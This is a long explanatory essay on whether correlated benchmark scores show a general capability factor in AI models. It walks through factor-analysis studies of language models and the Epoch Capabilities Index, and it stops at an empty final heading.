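# Correlated benchmark scores as evidence of general capability in AI models

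## The charge of narrow skills and the reply from correlated scores

Developers and outside researchers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. A benchmark might contain a few hundred science questions with one right answer each, or a batch of software bugs with programs that check whether a proposed fix works. Dozens of benchmarks exist, covering skills such as mathematics, coding, video understanding and operating a desktop computer. A model that does well on one tends to do well on most of the others, and the correlation is strong enough that a single number per model can summarise a large part of the differences between models. Researchers disagree about why. The pattern may reflect a general ability, comparable to what psychologists call general intelligence in people. It may also reflect how companies train their models, or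 the kinds of task that people turn into tests. The explanation affects how far people can trust a score to predict performance on tasks outside the benchmark.

Critics of benchmarks often charge that developers train to the test. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that a developer with enough training data can give a model skill without any general capacity to reason. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made a more specific version of the charge in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he thought the training went wrong (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

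Sutskever was puzzled that models did very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact seemed to lag far behind and they still made odd mistakes. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

Sutskever's explanation depends on a difference between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous quantity of text, and developers don't have to think hard about what to include because they include everything. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses tasks that people have chosen. Each task is paired with an automatic grader, and together they are called an environment. The model works on the task, perhaps for thousands of steps, and the grader scores its solution. Training then makes the steps that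 led to good solutions more likely. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams that just produce new environments and add them to the mix. He suspected that these teams "take inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to, because everyone wants the model to look good on release day.

The other half of the charge is that practice on test-like tasks doesn't make a model better at everything else. If it did, such practice would do little harm. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem they can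 find and then generate more. In this story, the first student has what could be called "eval-shaped skill", an ability that shows on tasks resembling the tests and fades on other work.

Sutskever offered this as a guess and said it could explain a lot of what people were seeing. He also suggested another possible explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. He gave no measurements for either.

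### The reply and its weak premise

Correlated scores look like evidence against him. Spelled out, the reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If training gave models only eval-shaped skills, scores on unrelated benchmarks would come apart, because practice for one test would not help with another.
2. Scores on unrelated benchmarks do not come apart.
3. So the skills are not narrow.

The argument is valid in form, but its parts come from different people. Premise 2 rests on work like that of Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its newsletter described the correlations as "pointing to a common factor driving AI capabilities", which partly supports the conclusion, but did not present this as an answer to Sutskever. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, is more cautious. Epoch AI's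 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (the last word refers to Anthropic's Claude models) argues that scores would look about the same whether one deep ability lay behind them or developers had worked on many separate abilities at once. Anyone who accepts that argument has to give up premise 1.

The bolder inference appears in informal discussion. A commenter on *There is no IQ for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responded to the title by citing papers that find a general factor in language models. A second commenter agreed and added that the factor was reportedly about twice as strong as in humans, but was not confident that the research was good.

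Premise 1 is the easiest to challenge. It assumes that a company trains its model for one test and neglects the others, but companies with large budgets have no reason to do that. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the improvement on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and example answers "targeting these precise capabilities". A company that buys such material for medicine, mathematics and coding in the same year will see all three scores rise, even if training in one subject doesn't help with the others.

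### Correlation, components and rank

Picture a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The correlation between two columns measures how closely the models' positions on one benchmark line up with their positions on the other. If model i scores xᵢ on the first and yᵢ on the second, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

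The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square gives the fraction of the variance on one test that the other test accounts for, so a correlation of 0.73 corresponds to about 53%. Epoch's figure is a rank correlation, which applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their raw scores. This helps because scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark's scale.

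Calculating a correlation subtracts the averages x̄ and ȳ from the scores, so the result measures differences between models and does not show how good the models are as a group. If every model failed equally at some kind of work, correlations between the existing tests would not reveal it.

When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Krakauer uses the term in the same way for AI benchmarks, but also requires that at least five models have scores on both tests in each pair. Principal component analysis is a common way to summarise such scores. It first standardises the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights fixed to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component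 is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components.

The variances of the principal components are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, usually written λ₁, λ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. The statistics company SAS's *Calculating Principal Components* explains that they add up to the number of variables, which here is the number of tests, K. The first component's share of the total variance is therefore λ₁/K.

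There is one case that anybody can work out by hand. Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r. No test differs from the rest, so the first component weights them equally, at 1/√K each. The plain sum of K standardised scores has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r: each test contributes a variance of 1, and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. The weights divide this by K, which leaves λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r, and so

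share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five tests at 0.73 give (1 + 4 × 0.73) / 5 = 3.92 / 5, or about 78%. The other four components split the remaining 22% evenly. (Epoch's 0.73 is a median over pairs of benchmarks with differing sets of models, so the 78% illustrates the formula and does not estimate the share in Epoch's data.)

| Correlation between every pair | Share with 5 tests | Share with 15 tests |
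|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 53% |
| 0.73 | 78% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 92% | 91% |

The share of variance explained by the first component is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. With five uncorrelated tests, the first component still explains 20% of the variance. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share falls towards r as more tests are added. Real correlations differ from pair to pair, so using their average in the formula gives a minimum for the true share.

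Factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, sets aside the variance unique to each test before looking for what the tests share. In the equal-correlation case, one common factor would account for a share of the variance exactly equal to r, or 73%, compared with 78% for the first principal component. The literature uses both methods, so its percentages are not always quite comparable. In both methods, the general factor is the single dimension that best accounts for the shared differences between models.

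The residual is the part of a model's score that the general factor doesn't predict. If a model's overall level predicts 60% on a coding benchmark and the model scores 68%, the residual is 8 points, which may reflect luck or a real strength in coding. Large residuals across the benchmarks would mean that a single dimension was a poor summary of the scores, and Epoch AI uses the small size of the residuals as evidence that it is a good one.

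The rank of the whole table is how many numbers per model are needed to reproduce all its scores approximately. This meaning of "rank" is unrelated to the one in "rank correlation". Suppose the table has 50 models and 15 benchmarks, or 750 scores. If one dimension is enough, 80 numbers can approximately reproduce the table, with one for each model and two for each benchmark (its average score and how steeply its scores rise with the general factor). Subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores then leaves a table that is approximately rank one. If coding strength varied independently of everything else, each model would need a second number.

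### A factor is not yet a cause

The comparison with human intelligence goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published "General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured in 1904. At an English preparatory school, he compared boys' ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two tones apart. All fifteen correlations between these six abilities were positive, from 0.40 for music and tone discrimination to 0.83 for classics and French. Their average is 0.61, so the first component of his table must account for at least 68% of the variance. The sample was tiny, with 22 boys for the chief correlation. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share a "fundamental function (or group of functions)", and he postponed discussing what that function was. The words in brackets allow for more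 than one function. Correlations can show that one dimension summarises the boys' marks without showing whether one thing in the boys' heads produced them.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity captured by the first principal component of a set of tests, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the tests to correlate. People can consistently accept psychometric g and deny psychological g, as several schools of psychology do.

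The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), noting that whenever all correlations in a set are positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor to which every test contributes positively. Finding one therefore shows only that the correlations are positive. The factor isn't guaranteed to be large, but a large one is easy to get. When Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. He also analysed ten attributes of car models and found that the leading factor rose with price, engine size, weight, length and nearly everything else except fuel economy, so it amounted to the car's size. Size describes cars well, even though manufacturers have to build the engine and the seats separately.

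The theory of a single cause makes one testable prediction, which is that the residuals on different tests should not correlate once the general factor is removed. Spearman's own data roughly met this condition, according to Shalizi, but larger collections of human test scores did not. Meeting it would do little to establish a single cause anyway, because Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that many independent abilities can produce correlations that look like the effect of a single factor.

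### What narrow training would do to the scores

Spearman also came close to stating premise 1. Data from Columbia University showed smaller correlations between subjects than he had found among schoolboys. He replied that a university was the wrong place to look, because students there choose the subjects that serve their purposes and put their energy into those, which had weakened the correlations between their marks.

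This is a fair point about students, but it shows that premise 1 needs test-takers to specialise in different things. Specialisation lowers correlations in that case. If every student at Columbia had crammed for the same six examinations, and some students had crammed harder than others, their marks would have been correlated. AI companies often resemble these students in preparing for the same tests. Krakauer lists this among the ways models differ from human test-takers, since the companies know the benchmarks and optimise for them.

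Suppose there are five skills, each measured by one test, and practice in one skill doesn't improve the others. Each company spreads its effort evenly over the five skills, but some companies put in much more effort than others. A model's score on each test is its maker's effort plus a factor specific to that test. If effort accounts for 73% of the variance on each test and the test-specific factors account for the other 27%, every pair of tests correlates at 0.73 and the first component accounts for 78% of the total variance, as in the example above. The correlations would be the same if a single general ability replaced effort.

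If the companies instead have equal budgets and spend them on different tests, the correlations turn negative, though the skills are exactly as narrow as before. The size of a correlation depends on how companies divide their effort at least as much as on whether skills transfer. Low correlations would not prove that skills are narrow either. Spearman noted that selection had made the Columbia students more alike in ability than schoolchildren, and correlations are weaker in a group of similar people whatever the nature of the ability.

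So premise 1 fails as a general rule, but it can be repaired for special cases where someone knows that developers did not prepare for a particular test. Burnham sketched such a case in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast episode. He would keep one benchmark of dull office work and another of video games hidden, and watch whether progress arrived on both at the same time. If it did, he would see something interesting emerging. But he noted that a company might have bought a reinforcement learning environment much like one of the hidden tests. So even if a test's questions are kept secret, models may still be trained on similar ones.

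### Three explanations to tell apart

Models may have one real ability that helps with many tasks, including tasks no developer prepared for. If so, Sutskever is wrong about generalisation, regardless of what inspired the environments. A model with a high general factor should do well on unfamiliar problems, and training in one field should raise scores in distant ones. In the interview, Patel described a similar effect as a research goal, where an approach learns from one environment and improves at something else.

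Developers may instead be improving many separate abilities at once. This is Sutskever's charge of narrow skills, extended to developers with the money to train many of them. Each score would then accurately measure the skill it tests, but high scores on twenty benchmarks would be poor evidence about a task unlike all of them. Models should be strongest where their developers focused, and the correlations should weaken on tasks that no developer trained for. Such models could still be very useful, since a company that prepares for enough kinds of work may cover most of what its customers want.

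The remaining explanation is that the benchmarks described as unrelated in Premise 2 can have a great deal in common, even when they cover different subjects. Most consist of self-contained problems with a clear specification and an answer that somebody can check. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham made this point about GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. GDPval covers a wide range of digital work, but the model receives the documents it needs and usually returns one document, which is rarely how work is done in a real job. If models are weak at whatever such tests leave out, their scores can correlate strongly even though all the models share that weakness.

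The three explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance may differ between fields. The last is the hardest to detect from a table of scores, because the evidence for it lies in tasks that the table omits. On the same Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski discussed GPQA, a set of science questions so hard that a web search does not help. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would get half of them right, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than the ones that followed.

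## The first factor analyses of language models

Factor analysis needs scores from a sizeable group of test-takers who have all taken the same tests. This became possible for language models once dozens of them existed and Stanford researchers, in a project called HELM, ran them on a common set of tasks and published the scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used those scores for the first factor analysis of language models.

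The study analysed the scores of 29 models (GPT-3 and its contemporaries) on 27 tasks, which included summarising BBC articles, solving school mathematics problems and predicting the next word of a text. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Burnell and colleagues chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances a factor model's fit against its simplicity. They named each factor after the tasks with high loadings on it (a loading is the weight linking a task to a factor). Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling for 31% and reasoning for 17%.

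The paper's best evidence that these abilities are separate comes from instruction tuning, a stage of training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50), which could not happen if both scores reflected a single general ability. The lower language modelling scores make sense because tuning pulls a model away from predicting text, the task it was first trained on.

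The three factors depend on very few models, though. One common measure of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample and ran a second, Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples. It produced nearly the same factors, but from the same few models. On reasoning, two successive versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11, while no other model scored above 1.04. Summing the squares of the 29 published scores shows that these two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning, so the reasoning factor mostly separates one OpenAI model from the rest. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the variance by itself.

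### One factor, with two figures for its size

A few months later, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a single factor. Ilić analyzed all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the website Hugging Face, and kept 22 tests. Nineteen of them were subject sections of the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance, as it did on an older leaderboard with 88 models. He compared this with 40% in people, which is probably the source of the LessWrong commenter's "twice as strong".

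Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac then published a second study in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024. They used 591 models and 12 tests, found an average correlation of 0.73 and put the general factor's share at 66%. The 85% and 66% figures come from different language models, tests and factor models, although later papers quote both as if they described the same finding.

The 66% comes from a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower one. Ilić and Gignac had expected four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That model did not fit, but one with a general factor and a single narrower factor, which merged reading and writing with subject knowledge, did. In such a model, the square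 of a test's loading on the general factor is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, and the average of these squares over the 12 tests is 66%.

Ilić and Gignac also reported an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This measures how much of the variance in the total score, rather than in the separate tests, comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / variance of the total score

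Here λ₁ to λ_K are the general loadings of the K tests, and the total score is the sum of their standardised scores. Suppose that 12 tests each load 0.81 on the general factor and have nothing else in common. The numerator is (12 × 0.81)², or 94.5. Each test adds 1 − 0.81² = 0.34 of variance of its own, or 4.1 for all twelve, so omega is 94.5 / 98.6, or 0.96. With only three such tests it would be 0.85. Omega is higher than the share of variance because the peculiarities of single tests partly cancel out in a sum, and more so when there are more tests.

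An omega of 0.94 means that a model's total score is a very good proxy for the general factor, but it doesn't show what that factor is. The models from the imaginary companies in the previous section had five unconnected skills and differed mainly in how much effort their makers had put in, yet their scores would give an omega of 0.93.

### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
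|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three, correlated with one another |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | One |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general, one narrower |

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Four of the HELM tasks measured language modelling directly, three of them by how well a model predicts ordinary text. The leaderboard had no such tasks, so a language-modelling factor could not have appeared there. Some also comes from the choice of models. Burnell and colleagues studied both tuned and untuned models, and tuning moved reasoning and language modelling in opposite directions. Much of that contrast would have been hidden if every model had gone through the same tuning.

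The fitting method may matter most. Burnell and colleagues divided the shared variance among three factors and allowed those factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. A bifactor model would assign this kind of overlap to a general factor. A researcher looking for a large general factor could have found one in the same HELM scores. With 27 tests and an average correlation of 0.56, the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance, by the formula in the previous section.

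Ilić faced a similar choice in 2023. Parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors larger than those in random data, indicated two. He kept one, because the two correlated at 0.8 and the second was the main factor for only one test, a set of questions about common misconceptions. That seems reasonable, but it means the one-factor result was partly his decision. The two studies' results are more alike than their main conclusions suggest, since both found mostly positive correlations and a lot of shared variance.

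### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac noted that their 12 tests were all verbal and that none measured visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed, which are standard parts of human intelligence tests. They also had no good measure of fluid reasoning, and two of the tests they used for it were largely mathematical. A strong common factor is less surprising in so narrow a set of tests. Ilić had shown in 2023 that general factors from two separate halves of a random set of tests correlated at 0.99, but most of the tests in both halves came from MMLU.

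Ilić and Gignac also left open whether their factor reflected "true artificial general intelligence or merely artificial general achievement". Psychologists distinguish ability from achievement, which is what somebody has already learned. A puzzle of an unfamiliar type tests ability, while a history exam mostly tests achievement. In an earlier paper, Gignac and Eva Szodorai had argued that an intelligence test needs novel problems and that, given how developers train language models, there is more evidence that the models have achievement or expertise than intelligence.

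This distinction resembles the one between a real general ability and developers improving every ability at once. In his 2023 paper, Ilić suggested that the factor might be stronger in models than in people because no model had been trained disproportionately on one ability. If so, evenly spread training would explain part of the factor's strength, and that strength would be only weak evidence against Sutskever's view.

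### Variants of the same models

Anyone could submit a model to the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many people submitted adapted versions of models released by large companies. Ilić listed a random selection of 25 models from his 2023 sample. Four have "Llama", Meta's model family, in their names, and others, such as the versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, also derive from Llama.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a leaderboard lists 100 slightly adapted copies of a weak model and 100 of a strong one. If the strong model is better at everything, every pair of tests will correlate at nearly 1. The calculation treats this as 200 separate cases, though the data contain only one comparison between two models. Near-copies always make the result look more certain than it is, but they don't always raise correlations. If each of the two models were better at half the tests, many correlations would be close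 to −1.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and tried three ways of removing those that were too similar, the strictest of which cut 85% and left 591. They argued correctly that models with the same architecture, size and even training data can still differ in many other ways, such as how long they were trained. But two models built on the same base got most of their training from the same text, so the number of independent cases is probably well below 591, though nobody knows by how much. The HELM sample had the same weakness on a smaller scale, with 17 of its 29 models coming from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

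### Rating the questions instead of comparing the models

Some researchers think factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI models. The ADeLe Team, which developed a method called ADeLe, makes this case in a 2026 essay, *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*. The team argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a broad range of tests, and that AI has neither advantage. If nearly all models of one generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the ability explains no differences between them and no factor appears for it. A factor analysis of the next generation may then find different factors.

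The objection is fair here because these results come from old models. The newest model in the HELM study dates from January 2023, and Ilić and Gignac's data are from March 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has since reported a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 newer models.

ADeLe, the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), starts by rating what each question demands. It uses 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a natural science or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then worked out each tested model's level on each scale from how its success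 rate fell as the demand rose. These levels don't depend on which other models are in the sample. In the paper's simplified example, a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

The ratings also help to predict performance on single questions. The ADeLe Team tested this with a predictor trained on them. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time, or 85% on types of task absent from its training. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that, for new tasks, the two factor studies offer only a rough judgement about which abilities might help.

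That helps anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a task, but ADeLe doesn't refute the general factor. Zhou and colleagues defined the 18 scales in advance, so their number isn't evidence that models vary in 18 separate ways. A better model could be higher on all of them. Models could also have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, if the factors only describe differences between models. The ADeLe Team calls these beliefs inconsistent, but every model could have the same jagged profile, with better models higher at every point, and a single factor would then account for all the differences.

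### Model size and the general factor

Another criticism is that the general factor may only measure a model's size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examined this using 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

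Kearns compared two existing approaches. An ordinary factor model explains a model's scores x by a few hidden capabilities f, the loadings L and an error e for whatever is peculiar to each test:

x = Lf + e

This leaves out model size, which is known for AI models and strongly affects their scores. The other approach, observational scaling laws, treats the first few principal components of the scores as capabilities and relates them to the scale of training. But principal components make no separate allowance for the quirks of single tests. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the equation above and adds another for where the capabilities come from:

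f = w · log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), w is how strongly size affects each capability, and ε is the part that size does not explain.

Kearns compared the methods' predictions by leaving out one task at a time and estimating the models' capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to link it to those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. It did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the gap between the two came from one task, a puzzle about sequences of events. Both clearly beat size alone, so the scores contain information about a model's capabilities that its size does not.

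Kearns's larger claim is that the general factor is an illusion created by size, but it was transforming the scores that broke up the dominant factor, and adding size had little effect. In an ordinary factor model of these data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. The structured model adds size and also transforms the scores, which stretches the differences near the bottom and top of each test's scale. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A model with the transformed scores but without size gave almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%.

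A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative. The 19 tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average was still 0.48. Size therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter of the correlation in this sample. The rest must come from other differences between models, possibly including their release dates.

A general factor could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Larger models may be better at reasoning in general. In that case, size is a cause of general ability, and controlling for it removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. Larger models may instead just have room for more separate skills and facts. Scores would rise together with size in either case, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right from scores and parameter counts alone.

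## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that span several years on one scale without a full table of scores, which the factor analyses of 2023 and 2024 needed. Nobody has such a table for these models, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the original method. It covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores existed, or about one in five. To fill the gaps, it uses ideas from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed to compare students who took different exams.

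### One equation for every score

Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes as capability moves away from that point.

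Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019, has a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150, the exponent on WeirdML is −0.08 × (150 − 145.4), or about −0.37, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.37)), or 59%.

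| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but worse at separating models further away, which all score near 0% or 100%.

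### Estimating everything at once

The index has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores, which is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a newer model scores 88%, so the newer model's capability is 20 points higher. The newer model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above the model's capability. If a third model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 30 points above the old model's, although the two never took the same test.

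Real scores don't fit together exactly, and the slopes are also unknown. So Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together by minimizing the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so both have to be set by convention, as with Celsius. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score, because only the difference C − D enters the formula. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues used an old benchmark, WinoGrande, as their reference point, and GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on that scale. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two.

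The current version is also Bayesian. It calculates how probable different values are, given the scores and some wide starting assumptions, rather than finding the single best set of values. A model's ECI is the average of its distribution, with a 90% interval around it. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, assuming that noise decreases towards the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they should differ by 6 points when it is 90%.

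Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for things like lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Scores near either end provide little information about how capable a model is, but Epoch AI keeps all the scores of a model that qualifies. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so any rise in ECI over time comes from the scores.

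These are the five highest values in data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |

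The intervals of the top four models overlap almost completely, so their order could easily change. Their lead over GPT-5 is much clearer. By the formula, a model with an index score of 162.5 should score about 80% on WeirdML and 97% on ARC-AGI, compared with 59% and 72% for GPT-5.

### How closely the benchmarks agree

The case for using one number rests on the correlations between benchmarks, which Epoch AI calculated separately from the index. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across a subset of benchmarks in which every pair had scores for at least five of the same models. Epoch's staff sorted these benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

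(The write-up is careless with these figures. It counts 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the two medians. The higher figure must belong to pairs within a category, since the summary describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them.)

Correlations between benchmarks are only a little lower across categories (0.68) than within them (0.79). The gap should be much larger if coding and mathematics were largely separate skills and companies differed in which they worked on. The small gap is evidence against the idea that each company trains for a few favourite tests, but not against the idea that they all train for every category.

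Epoch AI warns that many pairs of benchmarks have few models in common, and that those models weren't chosen at random. With only five shared models, two unrelated tests would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The median over a hundred or so pairs is less noisy than the correlation for any one pair, but the pairs aren't independent, because many of them include the same well-known models.

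The other warning is that benchmarks covering models from a wide range of dates will correlate strongly with one another. METR's Time Horizons, one of the benchmarks, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the second above the first. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so two good tests could easily rank them differently.

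Epoch AI also reports that ECI's correlations with the individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. As Epoch points out, this isn't independent evidence for a general factor, since the index is made from those same benchmarks. The median also adds little to the 0.73 correlation between benchmarks. If 15 tests all correlated with one another at 0.73, each would correlate with their plain average at √0.748, or 0.86. The low end of the range is more informative, because it means at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the index, despite contributing to it.

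### What the formula takes for granted

The equation gives each model a single capability number whether or not one number is enough, so the existence of the index can't show that models differ along only one dimension. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption of a single dimension "is of course not the case" and that they made it for simplicity, to see whether the most basic version of the method would give informative results.

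The current version of the index also assumes the positive manifold, so the manifold can't be one of its findings. It allows only positive slopes, which means a more capable model can never have a lower expected score on any benchmark. If better models did worse on some test, the fit could only give that test a very shallow slope and a lot of noise.

The size of the residuals can count as a finding. If skill at coding and skill with images were unrelated, and models scored 80% where they were strong and 20% where they were weak, a quarter of the models would be strong at both, a quarter weak at both, and half strong at only one. The fit might place the models strong at both at the top, those weak at both at the bottom, and the specialists level in the middle. It would then predict 50% for every specialist on every test and be wrong by 30 points each time.

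The real residuals are much smaller. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores one benchmark at a time. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. For the whole table the figure is 86%, but this is weaker evidence because much of that variance comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. Giving each benchmark its own difficulty would account for that variance even if models had ten separate abilities.

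All these percentages should be discounted somewhat. The 71% and 81% come from comparing the fit with scores used to produce it, and a typical AI model had only about seven scores to determine its capability. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the statistical model to nine tenths of the scores and predicts the rest, gave a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is accurate enough for a rough comparison between a strong AI model and a weak one, but often not for comparing two frontier models, whose scores on a benchmark may differ by less than that.

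Some of the misses also vary by developer, which would be unlikely if they were pure noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

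One dimension may also fit as well as it does because the index leaves out some scores. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) understands the index to ignore benchmarks that need vision when it rates a model that can't process images. This seems fair to the model, but it removes some of the scores that a single number would have fit worst, since a model could be excellent with text and score nothing on pictures.

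### Looking for signs of practice

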